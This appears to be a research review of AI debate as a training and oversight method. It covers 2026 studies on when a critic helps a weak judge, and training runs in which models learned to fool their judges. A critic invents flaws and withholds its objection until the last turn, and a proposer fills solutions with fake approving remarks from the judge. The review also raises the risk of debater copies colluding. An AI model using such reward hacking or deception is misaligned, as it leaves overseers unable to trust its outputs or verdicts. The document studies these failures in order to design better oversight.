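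The team repeated the experiment with other debaters and judges and with 30 randomly selected questions, and found broadly the same trends. They describe success with best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. They are right that it isn't sufficient, since best-of-N can't find habits that work across questions. But it may not be necessary, because a critic could learn through training to find counterexamples that it almost never finds when prompted.

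### When the judge benefits from a critic

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions that predict when debate helps. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to compare debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. In their debates, the critic could agree with the proposer, whereas Arcadia Alignment instructed its critic not to concede.

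They scored the judges by macro-F1. For correct solutions, precision is the share of the judge's acceptances that are right, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated the same quantity for the judge's rejections of incorrect solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

Debate improved macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of a debater with a weaker judge, and had no effect in the other two. The 7-point figure comes from rerunning one pairing with a simpler prompt, which cut its gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. In the successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points and left its rejection rate for correct solutions about the same.

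In each successful pairing, the critic was better at classifying solutions than the judge was on its own. The critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, but this was not enough for debate to succeed. Debate failed in two pairings because the judge was already about as good at checking as the critic.

The judges in the successful pairings also checked the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. These judges had worked through it in 91% to 100% of the debates they judged correctly. For gpt-oss-20B, one of the unsuccessful judges, the rate was 82% with consultancy but 31% with debate, where it mostly summarized what the debaters had said. In every pairing, the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, so the experiment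 can't separate their effects. Both may also reflect the models' general ability.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems, and debate then beat consultancy in five of eight pairings. The table gives macro-F1 scores. In the last column, the judge saw the solution but no further arguments for or against it.

| Task | Debater / judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
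|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
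| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

In mathematics, debate gave gpt-oss-20B a 6-point gain over consultancy, but the last column shows that the judge did just as well with the solution alone. Debate only avoided the damage that a consultant's one-sided defense caused. The gains on the puzzles and for the larger Qwen pairing on code are more convincing, because debate beats both alternatives by a wide margin.

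One reader objected that macro-F1 could favor debate by rewarding balanced verdicts. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it accepts half of them, but only about 0.40 when it accepts 90%. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect would explain about 1 point of the 14-point gain on code. Accuracy also improved in all five successful pairings, by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

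### From an honest critic to a trained one

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings of the original study, the judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. There may be nothing to rebut when the critic is free to agree. Rebuttals probably mattered more in Arcadia Alignment's experiment because its critic had to attack every solution, so correct solutions needed a defense.

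The same reader also objected that a debate with a critic who may agree is not adversarial and is closer to a grading aid. This affects what the experiment can predict, because the critic was giving its honest assessment and had nothing to gain from misleading the judge. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, which suggests that the judge was mostly adopting a better-informed opinion.

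A later analysis gives more reason to think so. On code, the larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. Their transcript review had found that the judge nearly always checked the problem itself when its verdict was right. Those checking rates leave out wrong verdicts, including every case where the judge followed a mistaken critic.

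Copying an honest critic's opinion is a good strategy for a weak judge, but it becomes a weakness once the critic is rewarded for getting solutions rejected. A false objection that the judge doesn't check would then earn the same reward as a true one, so training would reward the critic for learning which false objections work. Testing the critic and judge before training, as Elasky and colleagues recommend, can show that the critic has more knowledge than the judge, but not that it will keep sharing that knowledge once training begins.

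## A 2026 run in which the critic learned to fool the judge

In 2026, Lennie Wells, Joan Velja, Shi Feng and Jacob Pfau described a training run in which a critic rewarded for rejections learned to mislead its judge. Their debaters wrote their own solutions, unlike the debaters at Anthropic and New York University, so the researchers could measure whether training improved the answers. It did, even as the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones.

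### Two protocols and two reference runs

The debaters were versions of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and weaker model from Meta. In a second set of runs, Qwen3-30B was also the judge. The judge's weights stayed fixed. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems.

In the shorter protocol, the proposer writes a solution, the critic responds, and the judge decides whether to accept the solution. The longer protocol adds a rebuttal from the proposer and a final reply from the critic. Wells and colleagues had also considered games in which each debater offers its own solution, but the two solutions were often essentially the same, so the debaters either agreed or argued about irrelevant details, whereas a critic always has something to dispute.

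Each training step used 64 questions with eight debates on each. The training algorithm compared the proposer's reward in each debate with its average over the eight debates on that question, and did the same for the critic. A run of 100 steps cost about $250.

Two other runs had no critic. In the consultancy run, the judge read only the solution. Wells and colleagues expected this run to set a floor, because a weak judge would give noisy rewards and the proposer might learn to exploit the judge. The other run used verifiable rewards, which come from checking the answer against the known correct one. They expected this run to set a ceiling, since it trains the model directly on what they were measuring. A good debate protocol would come close to the ceiling without using the answer key.

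### Better answers, worse verdicts

Proposer accuracy on held-out questions rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate protocols finished between consultancy and verifiable rewards, as the researchers had hoped. With the Qwen judge, the runs were too close to rank. That judge could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

In the longer protocol, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The stronger Qwen judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

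Wells and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained a mistake. For example, it would say that a solution was incomplete and did not meet the standard of a proof. In the longer protocol, it also learned what they call a back-stab. The critic first agreed that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut, and then declared it "INCORRECT" in the final turn.

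### Learning from a judge who rejects almost everything

A proposer can improve while losing most of its debates, because training only requires correct solutions to win more often than wrong ones.

Suppose that a fraction *a* of the proposer's attempts at a question are correct, and that the judge accepts correct attempts with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average reward is *at* + (1 − *a*)*f*. Subtracting this average leaves

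correct attempt: (1 − *a*)(*t* − *f*)

wrong attempt: −*a*(*t* − *f*)

The difference *t* − *f* is *J* from the earlier discussion of random error. A critic that lowers *t* and *f* by the same amount makes the proposer lose more debates but leaves both expressions unchanged. Gupta and Joshi note that the cancellation is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the average reward, as it did here. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the signal but not its direction.

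The hypothetical judges below show how little the overall acceptance rate matters. The first three rows of results apply when half the attempts are correct.

| | Lenient judge | Harsh judge | Harsh judge who can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct attempts | 95% | 20% | 5% |
| Accepts wrong attempts | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Average reward | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Correct attempt, compared with average | +0.075 | +0.075 | 0 |
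| Wrong attempt, compared with average | −0.075 | −0.075 | 0 |
| Judge accuracy if 90% of attempts are correct | 87.5% | 27.5% | 14% |

The lenient judge and the first harsh judge give the proposer the same training signal, although the harsh one rejects four out of five correct solutions. When half the attempts are correct, both judges are 57.5% accurate. When 90% are correct, the lenient judge is right far more often, because accepting is usually the right decision. The harsh judge's accuracy falls to 27.5%, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

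Some of the fall in judge accuracy in the actual run could have happened this way, as the proposer improved. But this can't explain the whole fall, because the judge also rejected a larger share of correct solutions, and that share doesn't depend on how many solutions are correct.

### When the proposer would stop improving

The proposer stops learning if the critic's attacks succeed equally often against correct and wrong solutions, as with the third judge in the table. If they succeed more often against correct ones, *J* is negative and training makes the proposer worse. This could happen, for example, if correct solutions tended to contain more steps, which gave the critic more to attack.

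A very successful critic also leaves less room for a useful difference. *J* can't be larger than the acceptance rate for correct solutions, so if the judge accepts only 2% of them, *J* is at most 0.02. Most groups of attempts then provide no signal at all. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), if the judge accepts each attempt with probability *p*, the share of groups of size *G* in which every attempt gets the same verdict is

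*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

At the first harsh judge's average acceptance rate of 12.5%, all eight solutions in a group get the same verdict 34% of the time. At a tenth of that rate, this happens in 90% of groups, and in nearly all of those the judge rejects every solution. The proposer would have to learn from the other 10%. Graded scores could help, because a judge that rejects all eight solutions may still score some higher than others.

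The calculation also assumes that a verdict depends only on whether the solution is correct. If the few surviving solutions are those that sound most like finished proofs, the proposer will learn to sound like that, whether or not its answers improve. Proposer accuracy kept rising on these questions, so enough of the surviving solutions must have been correct. That could change if the critic later learns attacks that work equally well against correct and wrong solutions.

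### Why unfounded criticism paid

Wells and colleagues mainly blame two features of the game. The critic was rewarded only for getting solutions rejected, not for honesty, and it always spoke last.

The first feature becomes more harmful as the proposer improves. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions when the critic agrees with them, but only 20% when the critic attacks them. Suppose also that the judge rejects 95% of wrong solutions, which the critic attacks in either case. The critic's win rate is then:

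| Share of solutions that are correct | Critic attacks only wrong solutions | Critic attacks every solution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 14% | 81.5% |

Attacking correct solutions adds 37.5 points to the critic's win rate in the first case and 67.5 in the second. A better proposer leaves fewer real mistakes to find, so the critic depends more on invented ones. The implicit curriculum also gives the critic more reason to mislead the judge as the proposer improves.

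Wells and colleagues didn't assign sides, partly to keep the original game's principle that no player has to lie. Their proposer never has to, because it can always try to give a correct solution, but a critic facing a correct solution can't win honestly.

The prompts could not reliably prevent this. The debaters' instructions included a note about seeking the truth, but the reward still favored a critic that ignored it. Critics lost when they agreed with correct solutions, and training made agreement less common. The back-stab is a partial exception, because the critic still agrees but uses the agreement as part of its attack.

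### The advantage of speaking last

The critic has the last word in both protocols, but in the shorter one it has only one turn to make its case. The longer protocol was supposed to give the proposer a chance to answer, but the critic withheld its objection until the end, when the proposer could no longer respond. The critic also gained a second opportunity to influence the judge. This may be why the effect was so strong in the longer protocol, although a single pair of runs can't establish that.

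Competitive debaters have a similar problem. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a response to an earlier presentation of the project, describes how American policy debate deals with it. Debaters must introduce their arguments in long opening speeches, and the shorter rebuttals that follow may only develop or answer those arguments. The side defending the proposition speaks last, but in return it has to answer two opposing speeches in a row with a single short one.

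Letting the proposer speak last would remove this critic's advantage but could give the proposer a similar one, since it too could save a misleading claim for the end. The rule against late arguments deals with withholding directly, but the judge has to enforce it by ignoring new arguments in the final speech, as a human judge can. A judge that can be swayed by an emphatic "INCORRECT" may not manage to do this.

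### Possible repairs

Wells and colleagues suggest two changes to the game. One is a large penalty for the critic if the proposer can show that a criticism is unfounded. This would reduce the reward for inventing flaws. But if the same weak judge decides whether the proposer has succeeded, the critic has a reason to make its false objections harder to expose, and the proposer has a reason to call true objections false.

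The other is to have both players write their final statements at the same time, so that neither can respond to the other's. In the comments on the policy-debate post, Ethan Elasky, who led the two studies of when debate helps a weak judge, supported simultaneous speeches but pointed out that both sides could still save arguments for the end. Elasky would add a rule that each side must present its full case at the start and may later respond only to new developments. Another option is to let a player give up some of its reward for an extra round, which a proposer could use to answer a false claim that the critic first makes in its last turn.

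David Africa, a former competitive debater, was more cautious in the same discussion. He said that extra roles and rules make a debate game harder to analyze and may weaken the benefit of self-play, which is simplest when both players do the same job. He also warned that training a model to argue aggressively might affect its behavior elsewhere. Wells and colleagues don't know whether repairs like theirs would together produce a robust protocol or each just expose a subtler failure.

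### Whether the critic's dishonesty matters

A developer would normally deploy only the proposer's first answer, so Wells and colleagues suggest that unfounded criticism may be acceptable as long as the answers improve. Kenton and colleagues, who had to limit the critic's words in their larger experiment, make a similar argument. They compare the critic to a defense attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they say this forces the proposer to produce a solution that can withstand any attack.

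The comparison works only if the attacks do more damage to wrong solutions than to correct ones. A developer with an answer key can check this by measuring *J* or proposer accuracy. Without a key, the developer would see the proposer losing most of its debates, which could mean that the solutions were bad or that the critic was fooling the judge. Reading the transcripts might settle the question, as it did here because the critic's tactics were crude. A critic that invented plausible mathematical errors would be much harder to catch this way.

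### One seed and an almost solved task

Wells and colleagues present the run as an illustration and give several reasons not to rely on the comparison between protocols. The published curves come from a single random seed, although their other experiments were consistent with them. The researchers also spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for consultancy, so some of debate's lead could come from better prompts. They did little to improve the Llama judge's prompt.

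They also didn't test what each part of the debate contributed. Most importantly, they didn't compare against a critic that stays fixed while the proposer trains. Using best-of-N, Arcadia Alignment found that a prompted critic was about as useful as an optimized one. If that also holds in training, the accuracy gain came from having a critic at all, and training the critic mainly taught it to fool the judge.

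Kenton and colleagues, whose team at Google DeepMind was working on a similar experiment, object that the task was too easy. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH questions and judge solutions to them. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which artificially weakened it and left room for improvement.

The objection affects both findings. Some of the rise in proposer accuracy may have come from the model learning to fit its work into 768 tokens rather than learning more mathematics. That would help explain why accuracy rose even under consultancy with the weak judge. An easy task also leaves the critic few real errors to point out, which is when unfounded criticism earns the most reward. Harder questions would give an honest critic more errors to find, at least until the proposer learned to solve them.

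Wells and colleagues have struggled to find better questions. They want tasks that are easy to score but that large open models can still improve on, and developers have already trained their models heavily on many of the obvious candidates. The team has since moved to a cheaper training setup and begun testing other datasets, along with protocols in which the judge compares two proposed solutions.

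## Google DeepMind's 2026 training runs

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to convince a weaker judge that its mathematics was right. The model learned to fool the judge, and its answers got worse. When the researchers added a critic, the model's answers peaked higher and stayed good. This result, from August 2026, is the best evidence so far that self-play debate can improve a model's answers without an answer key. However, the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because a critic without a limit also fooled the judge.

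### A model that outgrows its judge

The model in training was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with its weights frozen. The questions came from a private collection similar to the AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students, and were split evenly between training and validation. On its own, the judge answered 66.7% of the validation questions correctly. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use each generation of models to grade the next, and this setup copies that situation.

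One model played both proposer and critic, with a separate prompt for each role. The judge voted eight times, ruling only on whether the proposer's final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Training used the correct answers only in one comparison run with verifiable rewards; in the other runs, they served only to measure the results.

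Training one model in two roles requires deciding which text to credit for a verdict. For each question, the software randomly picked one turn to train, either the solution or the critique. It generated everything before that turn once, sampled several versions of the turn, and continued each one to a verdict. Only the chosen turn contributed to the update, so about half of the training went into solutions and half into critiques.

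### Training without a critic

In the baseline runs, the judge read only the solution. This is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, in which a model's judgments supply the rewards. Reward kept rising, while accuracy rose briefly and then fell.

The model's main trick was to fill its solutions with invented approving remarks from the judge and from an opponent named Bob. Its prompt told it to prepare for Bob, although no opponent took part in these runs. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The model also relied on unjustified shortcuts, used an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem itself faulty. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

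In one published example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The model's solution treated letter 9 as always the first one typed after lunch and gave the answer 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. Later in the solution, Bob finds that the logic "sounds right", and the text ends with several repetitions of the phrase "To be rewarded". The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted it.

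Kenton and colleagues also tried two remedies without a critic, and both did worse than the baseline. Requiring short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and hacking eventually became more severe. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred made the model hack the judge faster. This second failure matters for self-play because competition between two solutions from the same model didn't protect the judge when neither side could point out the other's mistakes.

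### Measuring the judge with a correlation

Kenton and colleagues tracked hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the true answers. It uses four counts: correct answers the judge accepts (*TP*), correct answers it rejects (*FN*), wrong answers it accepts (*FP*), and wrong answers it rejects (*TN*).

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

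The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Kenton and colleagues counted a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

The following invented example shows why they preferred it to accuracy. In each column, 750 of 1,000 answers are correct.

| | Judge before hacking | Judge fooled by the proposer | Judge fooled by the critic |
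|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct answers | 90% | 98% | 50% |
| Accepts wrong answers | 30% | 80% | 10% |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Judge accuracy | 85% | 78.5% | 60% |
| MCC | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| *J* | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

A proposer that has learned to fool the judge cuts the MCC almost in half here but lowers judge accuracy by only 6.5 points, because most of its answers are correct. The MCC also falls when the critic fools the judge, so it can detect hacking by either player.

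It is closely related to *J*, the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. If *a* is the share of answers that are correct and *q* is the share that the judge accepts,

MCC = *J* √[*a*(1 − *a*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))]

MCC and *J* always have the same sign, but they can rank judges differently. In the table, the two fooled judges have similar MCCs, although the one fooled by the critic has more than twice the *J* of the other. A stable MCC is good evidence that the verdicts remain informative, but it doesn't measure exactly how much the proposer can learn from them.

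### What the critic changed

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining.

| Training method | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Verifiable rewards | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate's peak of 74.7 was 2.1 points above the judge alone (72.6), so debate closed about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and verifiable rewards. That share is uncertain because it is the ratio of two small differences. If debate's true peak were at the bottom of its interval and the other two figures were exact, the share would be about 23%.

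Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak. They warn that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

They consider the stability more important than the extra 2 points. Finding the best moment to stop training requires an answer key, which isn't available for the tasks debate is meant for. A developer who trained past the peak would lose a lot of accuracy with the judge alone but little with debate.

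Some of the stability may have come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and used only half of each batch to train the solutions. Both changes would delay hacking as well as learning. An equally slow training run without a critic would show how large this effect was. But slower hacking alone doesn't explain why the debating model, at its peak, solved more problems than the baseline model ever did.

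The transcripts also suggest that the critic was useful. One problem was to find the smallest possible value of a product of two sums. The proposer found a lower limit for one of the sums and assumed that the sum could reach it, which gave an answer of about 15.86. The true minimum is about 15.97. The critic objected, in under 100 words, that the sum could not reach this limit, because at that value an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution. The judge tried at length to solve the problem and failed, but it was able to confirm the objection and ruled against the proposer.

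The critic narrowed a problem that the judge couldn't solve to a claim that it could check, which is how debate is supposed to help a weak judge. In another published debate, the critic invented a flaw in a correct solution to a problem about a geometric sequence, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

### Progress and then a plateau

Self-play win rates can't show whether the players are improving, so Kenton and colleagues used cross-play. They matched each checkpoint of the proposer and critic with opponents from 5% of the training run earlier and 5% later.

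Later proposers won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training. Later critics won more often against a fixed proposer for only about the first 25% of training. After these points, neither player improved consistently. Validation accuracy also leveled off about 40% of the way through training.

The implicit curriculum therefore seems to have worked for a while and then stopped. The critic, whose improvement is supposed to make the proposer's task harder, stopped improving first. Accuracy rose over the same period as the proposer's win rate, so at least part of the proposer's progress was real. Cross-play win rates alone could not show this, because they are based on the judge's verdicts and could reflect gains in persuasion.

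Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling. In a slow cycle, each checkpoint would consistently beat the one before it, but the late checkpoints did not. This test could miss a cycle that repeated within 5% of the run.

### Why accuracy stopped short of the ceiling

Kenton and colleagues don't know why debate leveled off below the accuracy that verifiable rewards reached. They found one clue by freezing the proposer and training the critic with the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so. It improved only slowly when it was instead rewarded for persuading the judge to reach the right verdict, which meant defending correct solutions and attacking wrong ones.

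The model could therefore learn to recognize mistakes but had trouble using that knowledge to change the judge's verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too noisy for the critic to learn which arguments work, or too resistant to changing its initial judgment. One published verdict shows how noisy the judge's reasoning can be. The proposer had wrongly answered 1,024. The judge miscalculated a root, asserted that 1,024 was the known answer, and then found its arithmetic mistake before ruling against the proposer.

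Random and consistent errors by the judge would affect the proposer differently, even at the same overall error rate. If 5% of verdicts are wrong at random, training is slower but still rewards correct answers. If the judge always favors its own wrong answer on the same 5% of questions, whatever the debaters say, the proposer gets more reward on those questions by giving that wrong answer. More training would not help, and accuracy could level off about 5 points below the ceiling.

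*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this worry. It analyzes debate as a learning problem, not just who wins with a given judge, and proves that a few wrong verdicts can lead to a large error in what the model learns. It also finds cases in which adversarial debate isn't the best way to learn from a judge. Neither result shows what happened in the Gemini runs, but together they make it less surprising that a judge with a stable MCC could still hold the proposer back.

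The rules may also have made the judge's work harder. Verdicts depend only on the final answer, so a critic who finds a real flaw in the reasoning hasn't necessarily won. The answer may still be correct, so the judge has to derive it independently. This removes part of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that the judge needs to check only one step.

Another possible cause is that the proposer and critic share weights, so learning one job may interfere with learning the other. The word limit may also have prevented the critic from explaining some errors.

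### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues also tested a weakened judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its written verdict to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the model hacked this judge faster than the standard one. A critic slowed the decline in MCC, and a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. Validation accuracy followed the same order.

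With a rebuttal, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge did without one. Its MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that the speed of the decline may matter more than the starting level. This fits the theory of random error, in which training with a judge whose *J* is small but positive still moves in the right direction, only more slowly. A rebuttal brought no benefit in preliminary runs with the standard judge, probably because the critic alone kept the verdicts reliable.

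The arguments were often poor. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and put its claims in bold and capital letters. When the proposer could reply, it also used bold, capitals and accusations. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in the version with rebuttals, and the solutions were better. The rebuttal may have helped partly because it let both players use the same rhetoric.

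The order of speaking probably mattered too. Here, the extra turn let the proposer speak last. In the longer game that Wells and colleagues tested, the critic spoke last, and its hacking was especially severe.

### When rewards and prompts disagree

In some runs, the prompt instructed the proposer to solve the problem privately, plant one subtle error and present the wrong answer as correct. Early in training the proposer followed this instruction clumsily, and once wrote in its solution that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". Over about the first 20% of training it learned to ignore the instruction, and in each version of the game its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with the normal prompt. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win than hiding an error.

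Training also overrode instructions to be honest. The default prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker", instructed it to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure of its role. Another prompt asked for the strongest evidence against every solution. Critics given either prompt ended up behaving the same way. They often conceded early in training, but late in training they rarely did and complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

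The same rule explains both results. Training overrode the proposer's instruction to give wrong answers because wrong answers usually lost, and it overrode the critic's instruction to confirm correct solutions because every confirmation gave votes to the proposer. The rule also fits a third case, in which Kenton and colleagues told a critic to cause wrong verdicts, which meant praising wrong solutions and inventing flaws in correct ones. Praising a wrong solution loses the critic votes, but inventing a flaw can win them. With the weakened judge, this critic kept inventing flaws throughout training.

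A developer therefore can't rely on a prompt to keep debaters honest if the reward favors something else. The results are less informative about a model that acquired deceptive habits or goals earlier in training, and Kenton and colleagues call prompted deception a relatively mild test. They also point out, in a blog post about the experiment, that debate depends on both players trying to win. Two copies of a model that already shared another aim could cooperate to mislead the judge. The researchers hope to begin with models that don't do this and train them so that neither copy has a reason to start.

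### The word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques kept getting longer. The judge favored long critiques, so the critic soon won on almost every question, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. This was worse than what Wells and colleagues observed, where accuracy continued to rise while the critic misled the judge.

Kenton and colleagues responded by limiting critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words. A player that exceeded the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess. The limit covered only text the judge could read, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. The solution had no word limit.

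A word limit helps because an honest critic often needs less room than a dishonest one. A real error may take two sentences to describe, as in the problem with the unreachable minimum, while a critic that has found no real error may rely on the number of its complaints. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, so the result didn't depend on one exact value. At 150 words, however, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game.

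The limit removed only one way of fooling the judge. Critics still used bold and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject a solution because of some catastrophic flaw. Kenton and colleagues write that, with current models and protocols, "hacking the judge is the default outcome" unless developers restrict the players. They attribute the critic's advantage partly to going second, since it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack.

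The restriction can also make a critic lose to a wrong solution, because a subtle error in a long argument may take more than 150 words to explain. This would be worse for a large computer program or a research report than for a competition problem. Kenton and colleagues want either better rules or judges strong enough to make such tight limits unnecessary.

It could also be hard to choose a limit for tasks that have no answer key. If the critic wins nearly every debate, that is an obvious warning that the game is out of balance, even to a developer who doesn't know the answers. A win rate of 60% would be much harder to interpret.

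### Whether only the first answer matters

A developer would keep only the proposer's first answer, so Kenton and colleagues say they mostly don't care what the critic does, even if it lies, as long as that answer ends up correct and aligned with what people want.

The runs suggest that a developer can ignore the critic's lies only if true objections still work better than false ones. When the critic was instructed to mislead the weakened judge, the verdicts became less reliable, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. In the runs without a word limit, true objections no longer worked better, and the critic's lies ruined the first answer as well as the verdict.

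A more serious problem is that the proposer and critic are the same model, so discarding the critic's text doesn't remove what the model learned by writing it. In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues say the main reason to use debate is to prevent supervision mistakes from rewarding bad behavior, which could spread into a general willingness to cheat. Yet about half of the training in these runs went into critiques, and some of the reward for those critiques was for bluffing. By the same reasoning, the bluffing could also spread into a general willingness to cheat.

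Some signs suggest that the behavior stayed within the critic's role. The same weights produced the nitpicking critiques and the proposer's turns, but late in training with the standard judge, the proposer didn't write the judge's lines as the baseline model had. It still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty. With the weakened judge, its rebuttals became more manipulative while its solutions improved. But all of these observations come from mathematics debates. To test the concern directly, researchers would need to measure the model's honesty on unrelated tasks before and after training. Using separate weights for the two roles would also help, though it would double the memory required.

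The critic's honesty also matters after deployment, when Kenton and colleagues suggest sometimes running the full debate to catch bad behavior. The people or models reading those debates would have to deal with the false objections the critic had learned to make.

### Whether the critic has to be trained too

Self-play is worthwhile only if training the critic does something that a fixed critic can't. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that accuracy with frozen critics was similar to or worse than with no critic at all. They concluded that it is essential to train the two players together. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, by contrast, a fixed critic usually helped, and optimizing it made no measurable difference.

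Both findings could be right, because a proposer in training can learn a habit that a frozen critic doesn't catch and reuse it on thousands of other questions, which can't happen in best-of-N.

Another result from Kenton and colleagues suggests that such habits generalize easily. When they repeated some runs with only 20% of the training questions, training with verifiable rewards produced much weaker results on new questions, but the ability to convince the judge carried over well. They attribute this to a judge tending to make the same errors on all kinds of questions, whereas solving each problem takes more specific skills. If a frozen critic also consistently misses certain errors, a proposer could learn to exploit that too.

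The critic's strength could also explain part of the difference. Arcadia Alignment's main critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was much stronger than its judges, and each solution's score could average up to 50 critiques. Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at checking solutions. A frozen critic that wrote one critique per solution and wasn't clearly better than Flash Lite might have added little from the start.

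Related work supports updating what a model trains against. In *Cooper* (2025), training a small model against a fixed reward model lowered its average score on mathematics tests from 54.9% to 38.9%. When the reward model was trained alongside it, the score rose to 58.0%. However, that experiment updated the equivalent of the judge, which debate leaves frozen.

*RLAC* (2025) comes closer to debate. A critic reads a biography or a program and names one fact that is probably false or one test that the program will probably fail. An external checker then tests that claim. The critic earns 1 if it finds a real failure and 0 otherwise, and the writer of the text earns the opposite. Critics trained during the game worked better than fixed ones. With an 8-billion-parameter model writing eight-sentence biographies, the method reached a factual accuracy score of 0.889. A method that checked every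 fact reached 0.867 with 5.7 times as many checks.

In *RLAC*, a critic gains nothing from a false criticism, because the checker looks up the fact or runs the test. Training makes the critic better at finding errors. In the Gemini runs, an adapting critic was useful, but training could also make it better at fooling the judge, so the word limit had to contain that risk.

The case for training the critic in debate still rests on preliminary runs. A more informative experiment would keep the judge and word limit the same and compare a critic frozen from the start, one trained throughout, and one trained for the first quarter of the run and then frozen, since the critic in the main runs stopped improving at about that point. If accuracy held up after the freeze, a sufficiently good critic would be enough without further training. If the proposer learned to beat the frozen critic, the later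 training must have mattered even though cross-play showed no progress, because the critic was still adapting to each new version of the proposer.

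## How people perform as judges

Models judged the debates in all the training runs at Anthropic, New York University and Google DeepMind, and in the run by Wells and colleagues. Arnesen and colleagues came closest to using human judges, because their model had learned to imitate human verdicts. In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reviewed earlier work on debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and listed three training runs, all with model judges.

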